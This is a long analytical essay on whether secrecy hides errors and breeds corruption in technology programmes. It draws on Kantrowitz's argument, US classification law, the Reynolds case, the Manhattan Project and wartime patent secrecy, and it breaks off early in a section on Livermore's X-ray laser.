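# Secrecy and openness in high-stakes technology programmes

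## Why secrecy is said to hide errors and breed corruption

Governments and companies keep some of their technical work secret so that enemies, competitors and criminals cannot copy it or find a way round it. At various times they have kept secret weapon designs, ciphers, reactor faults, methods of altering viruses and the internals of artificial intelligence systems. Critics argue that secrecy also hides mistakes, waste and crime from the people who could stop them. Defenders answer that a published discovery reaches hostile readers as fast as friendly ones.

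Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) made the critics' case in a short essay, *The Weapon of Openness*. He thought that in a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy gains more strength from opening its military research to its own public than its adversaries gain from reading it. He took the title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had said that openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz was a physicist with a long record in defence work. *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, T.A. Heppenheimer's profile of him in *Reason* magazine, credits his experiments with solving the problem of how a missile warhead survives its return through the atmosphere.

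### What secrecy consists of, and whom it shuts out

When a government classifies information, it legally restricts it to people who hold a clearance and have a need to know. A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with information up to a certain level of secrecy. Need to know is a separate judgement that the person's job requires the particular information, so a general with the highest clearance may still have no right to read a given file.

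In the United States, the president sets the rules for classifying information. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) contains the current rules, and the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, issued new appeal procedures under them in August 2026 (ISOO, 2026). An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction, and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure would cause. The official marks the information Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. If the official cannot name an earlier release date, they classify the document for ten years, or for up to twenty-five if the subject seems sensitive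 enough. Human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer.

People who copy or summarise a classified document carry its marking over to the new one, and they need no authority of their own to do so, so a mistaken marking spreads to later documents. In an August 2026 notice to industry, the US Air Force admitted to high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

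Compartmentalisation divides a secret programme so that each worker knows only what their own task requires. A spy or a careless employee can then give away only one piece. But the same division can stop an engineer working on one piece from noticing a fault in another. In the US, a special access programme is a classified programme with a shorter access list than usual and narrower oversight.

Companies cannot classify information, but the law lets them keep trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. Employees and partners sign confidentiality agreements, and the company can sue anyone who breaks them. The protection has no fixed end date, and companies don't need an official to certify a danger before it applies.

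The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Such a hazard is a reason for secrecy, while the arrangements above are means of achieving it. A university biologist who has never seen a classified document may still have results that would help somebody make a weapon.

Many arguments about secrecy go wrong because they don't specify who is being kept from the information. Secrecy towards rivals keeps a foreign state, a competitor or a criminal from using it. Kantrowitz did not object to hiding the positions of submarines, which plainly adds to a country's strength. But even this kind of secrecy can do harm. The cryptographer Martin Hellman argued in *Military Secrecy Threatens the Peace in This Nuclear Age* (Newsday, 1985) that it drove the arms race. A major weapons system took about ten years to go from plan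 to deployment, so each superpower had to guess at the other's future arsenal. Each added a safety margin and built more than it thought it needed, and the other took this as a reason to do the same.

Secrecy towards overseers keeps courts, legislators, inspectors or regulators from judging a programme. President Trump's Executive Order 14438 is a recent example. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* explains that the order in effect makes federal contractors route congressional questions about their government work through the White House before answering, so that officials can withhold communications under executive privilege. Secrecy can also keep information from colleagues. In an October 2026 memo reported by ExecutiveGov, Steve Feinberg, the deputy head of the Pentagon, complained that incorrect classification slows innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Secrecy towards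 the public does not require classification. According to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, the Pentagon has proposed a law that would let the defense secretary refuse requests for a wide range of unclassified records.

A programme cannot easily inform the public without informing its rivals, because a foreign intelligence officer can read whatever a voter can read. But it can in principle share its secrets with overseers and colleagues, such as a judge, an inspector or an engineer from the next building, without revealing them to an enemy. The main dispute is whether such a limited circle would correct errors as well as an open scientific community.

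### Kantrowitz's argument

Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information that public decisions require. A wider definition is more useful for comparing cases, in which openness means that people outside a programme have access to the information they need to judge it. Kantrowitz limited his argument to military technology in peacetime, and he warned readers about the interests on both sides. Scientists, himself included, start with a bias towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. Insiders in secret programmes gain status from access to deeper secrets, and for many that access is their main source of power.

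The argument begins with Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. Researchers put forward conjectures, test them and discard the ones that fail. Secrecy hinders both the trial and the elimination of error. A trial needs somebody who will listen to an unexpected idea, and people at the top of a hierarchy seldom do. The usual solution is to win support for the idea outside the hierarchy first. This is much harder in a secret project, because outsiders do not know what the problem is and insiders are not allowed to describe it.

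Eliminating error is the more important half, and Kantrowitz's best-known distinction is between ordinary and cherished errors. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful. Powerful people have a political, financial or personal interest in keeping a cherished error. An ordinary error, such as a wrong constant in a calculation, can become a cherished one if a director promises a minister a result that depends on it.

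Correcting an error that people are attached to takes an argument. In open science, that argument takes place in journals and at meetings, where a junior physicist with a better measurement can win against the head of a laboratory. In a secret project, the opponents cannot call in outside experts, so the dispute becomes political and the side with more political power wins. Both sides still use scientific language, so an overseer who listens to them may never realise that rank settled the question.

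Kantrowitz expected the damage from secrecy to grow with the ambition of the project. A small improvement to a familiar machine takes planning but little new knowledge, so it can be done in secret. A large advance takes research and invention, which produce many errors, and progress depends on how quickly people correct them. If he is right, the worst failures should occur in the secret programmes that attempt the largest advances.

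He also argued that secrecy breeds corruption. The leaders of any large public programme need political allies, and a technical decision may determine whether money goes to Ohio or to Texas. Admitting a weakness may cost them part of their budget. Leaders of unclassified work have to deal with criticism from outside scientists, but when the work is classified, people with a stake in a decision can often prevent anyone from questioning it. Others see that abusing secrecy works and goes unpunished, and some of them copy it. As the abuse becomes normal, the rules against it become harder to enforce, which makes further abuse less risky.

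Corruption takes time to spread, and Kantrowitz used this delay to explain why secrecy sometimes succeeds. He argued that a new organisation formed in an emergency recruits people who do not tolerate the use of secrecy to win promotion or fight other agencies, so for a while it can keep secrets without becoming corrupt. He explained the success of American wartime science this way, and said he was convinced that a long-established secrecy system would have produced a quite different result.

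This part of the theory is clever, but it makes the whole theory harder to test, because a supporter can always say that a success came before the decay set in. A fair test would need an estimate of when the decay should appear, and Kantrowitz gave none. If he is right, officials also keep secrecy in place after the emergency has passed, because its gains arrive quickly and everyone in the organisation can see them. The losses then build up where no outsider can measure them.

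Kantrowitz's remedy would leave the secret programmes in place and add uncoupled open programmes, meaning cheap, unclassified academic research on the same questions by people who had no access to the secrets and so could not leak them. He had in mind the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile defence, where the design of a decoy warhead would stay secret but the physics of telling decoys from warheads would become public. His model was academic cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, had opposed such research, arguing that a few outside mathematicians might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if a small open effort could find what foreign secret services had missed, it could also find what the NSA had missed.

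This is a good argument about finding errors, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the losses. The NSA loses intelligence when a foreign state repairs its codes, and Kantrowitz did not estimate that loss. The remedy also addresses only part of the complaint. An uncoupled programme can test a claim about nature, such as whether a sensor could ever tell two objects apart, but it cannot discover that a contractor has overspent or that a manager has hidden a test result, because the evidence exists only inside the secret programme.

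An earlier proposal by Kantrowitz gives a little evidence that public cross-examination can narrow a technical dispute. In the 1970s he called for a "Science Court", in which opposing experts would cross-examine each other in public to establish technical facts and leave the policy decision to others. Reason describes a trial of the idea at Dartmouth College in May 1985, in which four scientists examined the technical basis of missile defence. They found extensive areas of agreement and reduced much of the rest to specific questions. The account does not suggest that the missile defence programme changed course as a result, and Kantrowitz later described the Science Court idea as "almost completely in limbo".

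### The rule against classifying errors

American rules already forbid the abuse that Kantrowitz feared. Section 1.6(a) of Executive Order 12356, which Reagan issued in 1982 and which Kantrowitz quotes, bars officials from classifying information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. Kantrowitz was unimpressed, writing that the section orders criminals not to conceal their crimes, and he read its list as a short guide to how officials use secrecy.

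Obama kept the list in section 1.7(a) of his own order and extended it to decisions to keep a document classified, as well as the original decision to classify it. The order also contains something closer to an enforcement procedure, under which staff who believe in good faith that a marking is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must protect them from retribution, offer a review by an impartial official or panel, and tell them of their right to appeal to an interagency panel.

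The office's director explains in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that only people who already have access to the secret can bring these challenges. Members of the public can separately ask an agency to review a document for release, but they need to know enough about the document to request it.

The rule's weak point is that it only bars officials from classifying information "in order to" conceal a crime. In 2008 the American Civil Liberties Union sued for transcripts of detainees' tribunal hearings, arguing that officials could not properly classify them if they contained evidence of prisoner abuse. Judge Royce Lamberth disagreed. He held that the rule applies only when the purpose of classification is to conceal a crime, and he saw no indication of that purpose. *Violations of Law May Be Classified, Court Rules* (2008), from the Federation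 of American Scientists, argues that the ruling made the limit depend on officials' state of mind, which nobody else can verify, rather than on what they hide.

The rule has had more force outside the courts. In 2004 the Federation of American Scientists complained to ISOO that the Pentagon had improperly classified the Taguba report, which contained findings of criminal abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. ISOO investigated, the Pentagon released a declassified version, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reminded the whole department not to use classification to conceal violations of law. No one asked what the original classifier had intended. But the Federation could complain only because it already knew what was in the report.

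### United States v. Reynolds

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying nine crew and four civilian observers took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the crew and three of the civilians. The three civilians' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

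The Air Force refused. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, formally claimed privilege, saying the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission. Its senior lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that the Air Force could not hand over the material "without seriously hampering national security, flying safety" and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors on anything unclassified. The trial judge wanted to read the report himself to see whether it contained secrets. When the government refused to show it to him, he treated negligence as proved and ruled for the widows, and an appeal court agreed.

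In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not leave control over evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But under the test he set, a court should accept the government's claim of secrecy if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, and should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely a judge may examine the claim, but no need is great enough to override it once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. Vinson thought the widows' need was doubtful, because they had turned down the chance to question the survivors and because nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the crash.

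The widows then settled for a total of $170,000, according to the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association. That was 75 per cent of what the trial judge had awarded them.

The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, and in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned from an internet search that such records were available. The papers revealed little about the mission, according to the ABA Journal. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that they mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. The families went back to court with a complaint in which they called the papers "admissions of negligence" with no secrets in them and accused the Air Force of having lied to the judges. According to the Reporters Committee, the government's lawyers replied that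 material that looks trivial today may have been sensitive half a century earlier.

The families lost, but in *Herring v. United States*, Circuit Judge Aldisert (2005) ruled only on whether anyone had committed fraud upon the court, not on whether the report had deserved its secrecy. He set the standard very high because a finding of fraud would reopen a case that the Supreme Court had closed. The families needed clear proof that an officer of the court had committed an intentional fraud, aimed at the court itself, that had deceived it. Because they were in effect alleging perjury, they also had to show that the sworn statements had no truthful reading. Aldisert found that the statements could reasonably mean that the Air Force wanted to protect information about the workings of the B-29, as well as about the mission and the equipment, and that an accident report on a B-29 obviously contained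 such information.

He added that the report did name the electronics squadron and disclose that the mission needed an aircraft that could drop bombs and operate at 20,000 feet or more. A court could hardly judge, so many years later, what would have interested a Soviet spy.

The case supports Kantrowitz only in part, since it does not prove that Finletter or Harmon meant to hide negligence. Their motives became impossible to determine because the same document contained an embarrassing account of an accident and a few possibly sensitive details, and no judge had read it while the dispute was alive. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, who wrote a book on the case, argues that the Supreme Court could have let the widows' award stand or had a judge examine the report in private. Either course would have kept the report away from the Soviet Union.

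The case also counts against a simple version of his theory. Air Force investigators found and recorded the negligence, so secrecy towards the public did not stop the organisation from learning about its own mistake. It did harm the widows, who needed the finding for their lawsuit. A secret body may therefore discover an error without answering for it.

### Objections to the theory

Kantrowitz offered very little evidence. He observed that during the industrial revolution technology advanced fastest in western Europe and America, where societies were most open, and concluded that competition had shown the advantage of openness. The causation could easily run the other way, since wealth and security make it easier for a country to be open. He conceded to Reason magazine that he still needed to study the history of secrecy, which he expected to contain "a lot of Iran-Contras", a reference to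 the secret arms sales of the Reagan years. His essay is best read as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, and he seems to have known that it needed historical cases to support it.

Private companies seem to be a counterexample, since they develop most products in secret and many do it well. Several differences may explain this. Competition punishes a firm for protecting its mistakes sooner than war or an election punishes a government. Weak firms also fail and better ones replace them, so an industry can stay healthy while secrecy slowly damages the companies in it. Corporate secrets also tend to be short-lived because the product goes on sale, and a firm can bring in an outside expert with a signed agreement instead of a security clearance.

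Kantrowitz had partly anticipated this point. He distrusted operations that were exempt from both public scrutiny and "free marketplace control", so in his theory a market can take the place of an outside critic. This answers the objection but narrows the theory, and a market can replace a critic only for errors that customers notice. Buyers soon find out that a telephone is slow, but they may never hear that the factory nearly exploded.

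A more damaging doubt is whether the harm from secrecy grows over time. If secrecy makes an organisation somewhat more wasteful and somewhat worse at recognising mistakes, but by a steady amount, a government could reasonably accept that harm for as long as the military advantage was larger. Kantrowitz's argument requires the harm to grow year after year, so that every secret programme eventually passes the point at which it should have opened up. The record does not obviously show this. The NSA and the large defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and it would be hard to argue from their output that they were much worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s.

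His defenders can say that growing budgets may have masked the decline, that the same bodies might have done better in the open, and that secret organisations are well placed to hide their own waste. These replies are fair, but they are not evidence. Whoever asserts the decline has to prove it, and so far nobody seems to have done so. The weaker claim, that secrecy continually lets some errors go undetected, is easier to believe.

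Secrecy can also make people more honest. Ministers speak more freely in a closed cabinet meeting than in front of cameras, and an engineer may likewise admit a mistake more readily in private. An official who must defend every choice in public may pick the option that is easiest to justify over the one most likely to work. These are good reasons to protect the speaker or keep the discussion private, but not to hide the technical finding from people who can act on it.

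The most constructive alternative to Kantrowitz's position is selective disclosure, which means giving information to the people who will use it well and withholding it from those who will use it badly. In many fields this leads to publication, because no dangerous users exist, or they already have the information, or they could do nothing with it. In other fields it favours telling only a manufacturer, a regulator or an allied laboratory. An uncoupled open programme divides knowledge by subject and publishes everything on the open side of the line, whereas selective disclosure divides it by recipient. This is more flexible, but it requires someone to choose the recipients. A director who wants to protect an error has a strong reason to leave out the critic who would find it, so the scheme depends on who draws up the list and whether anyone else can add a name.

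### Five questions to put to a secret programme

Arguments of principle will not show how large these effects are. Studying particular programmes can at least show whether secrecy hides errors and breeds corruption in practice, provided researchers ask the same questions about each one.

1. What did the programme withhold, and from whom? Failures in a programme that hid its work from rivals but showed it to competent overseers would count heavily in favour of full openness. Failures in one that hid its work from everybody leave the limited circle untested.
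2. How did errors come to light, or fail to? Kantrowitz's theory predicts that secret programmes correct their ordinary errors reasonably well and keep their cherished ones until somebody outside the chain of command intervenes.
3. Who could check independently? A checker needs access to the evidence, the skill to understand it, and a livelihood that does not depend on the programme. The trial judge in Reynolds had the independence, and the government denied him the access.
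4. What did a person gain or lose by reporting a problem? A formal right to object means little if the last person to use it lost their job, and people inside an organisation usually know what happened to that person.
5. How long did the secrecy last? The answer bears directly on whether the costs of secrecy grow. The best evidence would come from one institution observed early and late, with its errors on record at both dates. The Waycross report stayed classified for 48 years, long enough that Loether, who brought the case back to court, belonged to the generation after the widows.

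## The Manhattan Project: wartime secrecy and what it cost

The Manhattan Project, run by the US Army from 1942, built the first atomic bombs and is the usual example of a secret programme that worked. This fits Kantrowitz's theory, since he thought a new organisation formed in an emergency could keep secrets for a while without becoming corrupt. The project succeeded quickly, but secrecy slowed the work from the beginning, and some of the people who corrected its mistakes had to break the rules to do so.

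### The physicists' own censorship

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. Within months, physicists in several countries had found that each split, or fission, releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, so a bomb looked possible. Scientists were the first to ask for secrecy, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history and guide for the officials who classify American nuclear research. From February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back results that might help Germany.

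He failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the French group and partly because the Americans disagreed among themselves. The government's uranium committee had no interest in controls either. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Physicists whose papers were withheld would keep their claim to priority, because the journal would eventually publish under the original date. In the meantime, a limited number of researchers received copies. Volunteers were running this system of selective disclosure eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

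The most important paper that physicists withheld concerned graphite, a form of carbon. The reactors they planned needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. American measurements showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, and the first American reactors used graphite. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. They never obtained enough for their key experiments.

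Quist thinks German research would probably have gone much better if the Germans had seen the American figure. That is plausible, although the American silence only left their mistake uncorrected and did not cause it. Germany also had other obstacles. In June 1942 its leaders decided against a full bomb programme because the work would take three or four years and would use materials and labour that the arms factories needed. A correct figure for graphite would not have supplied those materials or that labour. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the researcher Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign and concluded that he achieved limited or ambiguous success at best. If the silence did help, it was because German physicists kept relying on an error that others knew about but did not correct, which is the harm Kantrowitz feared secrecy would do to his own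 side.

The censorship also let some information through, and the lack of papers was itself revealing. Shortly after the Princeton physicist Louis Turner agreed to withhold a paper on making plutonium, a Berkeley group published a paper on the discovery of neptunium that contained a clue to the same idea, and Britain protested through its embassy. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing work on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

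### Compartments, and the exception at Los Alamos

Quist traces the Manhattan Project's compartmentalisation to civilians, although General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, usually gets the credit or blame for it. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, became head of a new committee of scientists to help the armed forces develop weapons. The committee compartmentalised its research, apparently to convince sceptical officers that professors could keep secrets. Its secretary later wrote that the practice had probably gone too far, but had also made the services more willing to share their own secrets.

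Groves enforced compartmentalisation strictly. The project broke up plant blueprints before distributing them, spread its orders for raw materials among many suppliers, and had some equipment made in one place and assembled in another. Groves also wanted to keep his laboratory leaders focused. He testified in 1954 that if he had shown them the whole project, "they would just be frittering from one thing to another". In 1946 he had conceded to senators that the restrictions perhaps kept some scientists from doing their best work, but he thought military security mattered more.

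Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, worked differently. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, promised recruits that they would know everything, and persuaded the Army to accept this. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992) describes the opening lecture, where the speaker told the staff outright that they were there to build a bomb. Scientists who had worked elsewhere on the project, and had known only what immediately affected their own work, were amazed and delighted. In return, they lived behind barbed wire and accepted limits on travel for the rest of the war. They could talk freely only inside the fence, and elaborate protocols still governed what Los Alamos could exchange with the project's laboratory in Chicago.

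Quist attributes the project's success despite its secrecy to the people it employed. They included most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists of the United States, Britain and Canada, along with refugees from Germany, Austria and Italy, so most of the people best able to use a result or find a fault in it already had clearance. This is a better explanation than Kantrowitz's appeal to the character of the recruits. It also implies that the success would be harder to repeat, because few secret programmes can recruit most of the world's experts in their subject.

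### What the compartments cost

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did the final enrichment of uranium for the bomb, and its staff handled some of the enriched uranium dissolved in water. If enough of it collects in one place, a chain reaction starts by itself and releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby. Water makes this easier because it slows the neutrons. In late 1945 the chemist Harold Urey told a Senate committee that the Y-12 staff had learned of the danger in these solutions only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit.

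According to *How a 26 Year Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge*, a page for visitors from Explore Oak Ridge, Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman in 1944 to teach the plant's supervisors how to store the material safely. Feynman was very junior and, as he recalls in *Los Alamos From Below*, had joined the project before finishing his degree.

The danger may have been smaller than the story suggests. J. M. Googin told Quist in 1988 that the plant's staff had known about the risk and designed their equipment to avoid it. He said the visitor recommended a larger safety margin, which the plant adopted, and that later measurements showed the original equipment would have been safe. In both versions, the plant got its safety advice from outside its own compartment. They could both be true if the designers understood the danger and the people storing the uranium did not.

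Secrecy also delayed the use of thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that the Naval Research Laboratory had been developing since before 1942. Groves knew by December 1942 that the Navy had a pilot plant, but the Army took no interest in the method until June 1944. Ross Gunn, a scientist at the laboratory, asked the project for information. His requests went to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's original uranium committee, who apparently never gave him any.

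Szilard told senators in December 1945 that at least two scientists had deliberately broken the rules to tell Los Alamos about the method. Oppenheimer's staff then officially requested the information they already had and studied it, he said, and Oppenheimer recommended the process to his superiors. An Army representative later told visiting senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Compartmentalisation helps explain why the scientists who saw a use for the method heard about it so late, but it cannot explain the whole delay, since Groves had known about the pilot plant for eighteen months.

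At the same hearings, Szilard said that compartmentalisation had kept American scientists from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who worked without compartments, worked this out and told Washington in mid-1941. Without the delay, he said, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

Szilard's dates do not support so large an effect. Starting in autumn 1940 instead of the middle of 1941 would have added less than a year of work, but the first test of a bomb came thirteen months after the invasion in June 1944. He also had a stake in the claim, because he was arguing against secrecy in atomic research while Congress was deciding how much to impose. But he was probably right that secrecy had slowed the project, plausibly by some months. Quist reports that Briggs failed to circulate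 an early draft of the British findings, that Breit was secretive about related research, and that the two men probably delayed the American work significantly.

This happened before the Army took over, when the effort was less than two years old. According to Kantrowitz's theory, a new organisation can avoid corruption for a time, but colleagues' ignorance of each other's work did damage immediately. The staff limited that damage by breaking the secrecy rules. Szilard said that men from other sites would drop into his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know, asking only that he not reveal their names to the Army.

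### What the spies learned and Congress did not

Few people even at the highest levels of government knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Most members of Congress did not know, although Congress paid for it. Oppenheimer testified, however, that a year before the bombing probably every physicist in the country had known what Los Alamos was doing, because so many of their colleagues had disappeared to the same remote place. The government's own *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943 reported that physics laboratories had used most of that year's uranium for research on energy.

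Hatz summarises work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that Soviet spying undermined the project's security and that even protection on the scale of Los Alamos lets key ideas leak. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though American estimates had predicted it would take about ten. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was one of the Soviet Union's most valuable spies, and the open discussion that helped the scientists there probably helped him too. Dividing the work into compartments would have limited what he could learn, but it would also have slowed the project.

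Secrecy therefore hid the project's spending from the members of Congress who were supposed to oversee it, but did not keep the work from the Soviet Union, the rival that later mattered most. Some of those in charge valued the freedom from oversight. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled telling the Air Force secretary in 1950 that nobody could repeat the Manhattan Project in peacetime, because nobody could establish the secrecy "essential to avoid interference with any such command". He may have been right that interference would have slowed the work, but secrecy that prevents interference also prevents outsiders from pointing out waste.

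### Eleven thousand secret patents

The US patent secrecy programme gives better evidence of how much secrecy slows invention in general than stories about one project can. Under a wartime law, the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret and suspend their applications. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), an economic study of the programme, puts the total at about 11,200 orders, or roughly one for every 25 patents filed. The orders covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other fields. Inventors could not appeal, and they risked two years in prison if they disclosed their inventions. On November 30, 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders.

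Gross identified 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives. He left out Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret after the war. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so he could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. He instead used the fact that secrecy ended on the same date for all the applications he studied. An application filed in 1940 could remain secret for five years, while one filed in early 1945 was secret for only months. Gross measured an invention's influence by whether later patents cited it. He compared secret and ordinary patents of the same technical class and filing year, and checked whether the gap between them changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

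Longer secrecy meant less influence for inventors without a wartime government research contract. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret for longer. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed later inventions rather than causing people to forget the originals. Government contractors showed no such loss. This may be because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with approved firms, but they also had a guaranteed customer, which could explain the difference instead.

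Companies that had received secrecy orders at high rates were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government contracts accounted for most of the effect. Gross cannot tell whether these companies stopped inventing or only stopped filing patents. He also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont and found that almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

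The orders do seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New technical words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This is good evidence about what the public could read, but not about what spies copied. The study measures lost invention rather than hidden error, so it supports what Kantrowitz argued about trying new ideas but does not test what he argued about eliminating mistakes.

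### Races against rivals who were not running

Many scientists joined the American project because they feared a German bomb. In June 1942, the same month the Army took charge of the project, Germany decided not to attempt a full programme of its own. Many Allied scientists still believed they were in a race until Germany surrendered in May 1945. Their fear had been reasonable in 1941, since fission had been discovered in Germany and the country had excellent physicists. American openness would not have corrected it later, because Germany kept its decision secret. Hellman's complaint that secrecy makes each side prepare for the worst applies here, except that only one side was building a bomb.

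The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a clearer case of secrecy at home protecting a false belief. In 1958 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly sooner. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later wrote that a 1961 estimate found four Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones. He said this invalidated virtually all the classified studies he had read and worked on. The analysts had made the error despite their access to secrets, although secret intelligence eventually corrected it.

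John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential election. Photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union suggested that there was no such gap, but they were classified, so his opponent, Richard Nixon, could not use them. Voters learned of the correction only after the election. Quist thinks this possibly affected the result, which was very close. The flights themselves were no longer secret by then, because Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May. Publishing the findings would still have shown the Soviet government how much the flights had photographed and how much they had missed. The American government could have weighed that loss against the value of an informed election, but the classification rules gave nobody outside the government a way to make it do so.

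### How the emergency became permanent

Several wartime leaders doubted that the secrecy should continue. In 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman advised Groves on what to release. It accepted good reasons for close control if war seemed likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. Kantrowitz later argued much the same, but neither he nor the committee had measurements to support the argument.

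The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. Quist explains that legislators found the line between them too hard to draw, and in early 1946 news of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada strengthened the case for secrecy. Congress chose broader control in the final Act, which became law on August 1, 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power.

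Information in this category is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even a private citizen with no government funding. Unlike ordinary classified information, it doesn't have to be owned or controlled by the government, and no official has to decide to classify it. Officials can only decide whether to release it. In principle, a scientist could produce a result and have no right to possess it.

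The government used this power against publishers. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

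A new Act in 1954 kept the rule but made it easier to release information, mainly so that companies could build nuclear power stations. Quist reports that some of those releases helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected, and India's nuclear test in 1974 raised further concern. In 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some of the released information again. The case against permanent secrecy therefore doesn't justify releasing everything, because withholding a design is much easier to reverse than publishing it.

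The born-secret rule has outlived the emergency by decades. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but warns that American courts presume such restraints on publication unconstitutional. Under regulations issued in 1998, the department can treat privately produced information as Restricted Data only if the energy secretary or deputy secretary personally decides to do so in writing. The secretary first made such a decision in June 2001, for a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers.

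## The X-ray laser: a disputed result inside a classified laboratory

The Manhattan Project was too short to show how decades of secrecy affect technical judgement. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had designed nuclear weapons in secret for about thirty years when its scientists began to argue over the X-ray laser, which was meant to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that would destroy Soviet missiles. Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, sent optimistic letters about the project to officials in Washington. Roy Woodruff, the manager responsible for it, drafted corrections, but the director discouraged him from sending them. The evidence is mixed on whether this was one of Kantrowitz's cherished errors, although it resembles one.

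### A laser driven by a bomb

In a laser, an energy source raises many atoms to an excited state. Light of the right wavelength then makes them release their energy as more light of the same kind, travelling in the same direction, so the beam grows as it crosses the material. X-ray lasers are hard to build because the atoms stay excited for only a tiny fraction of a second, and exciting enough of them at once takes enormous power, which a nuclear bomb supplies. Livermore's design, called Excalibur, surrounded a bomb with thin metal rods. Each rod would fire a beam along its length in the instant before the explosion destroyed it, so one bomb in space could in principle hit dozens of missiles.

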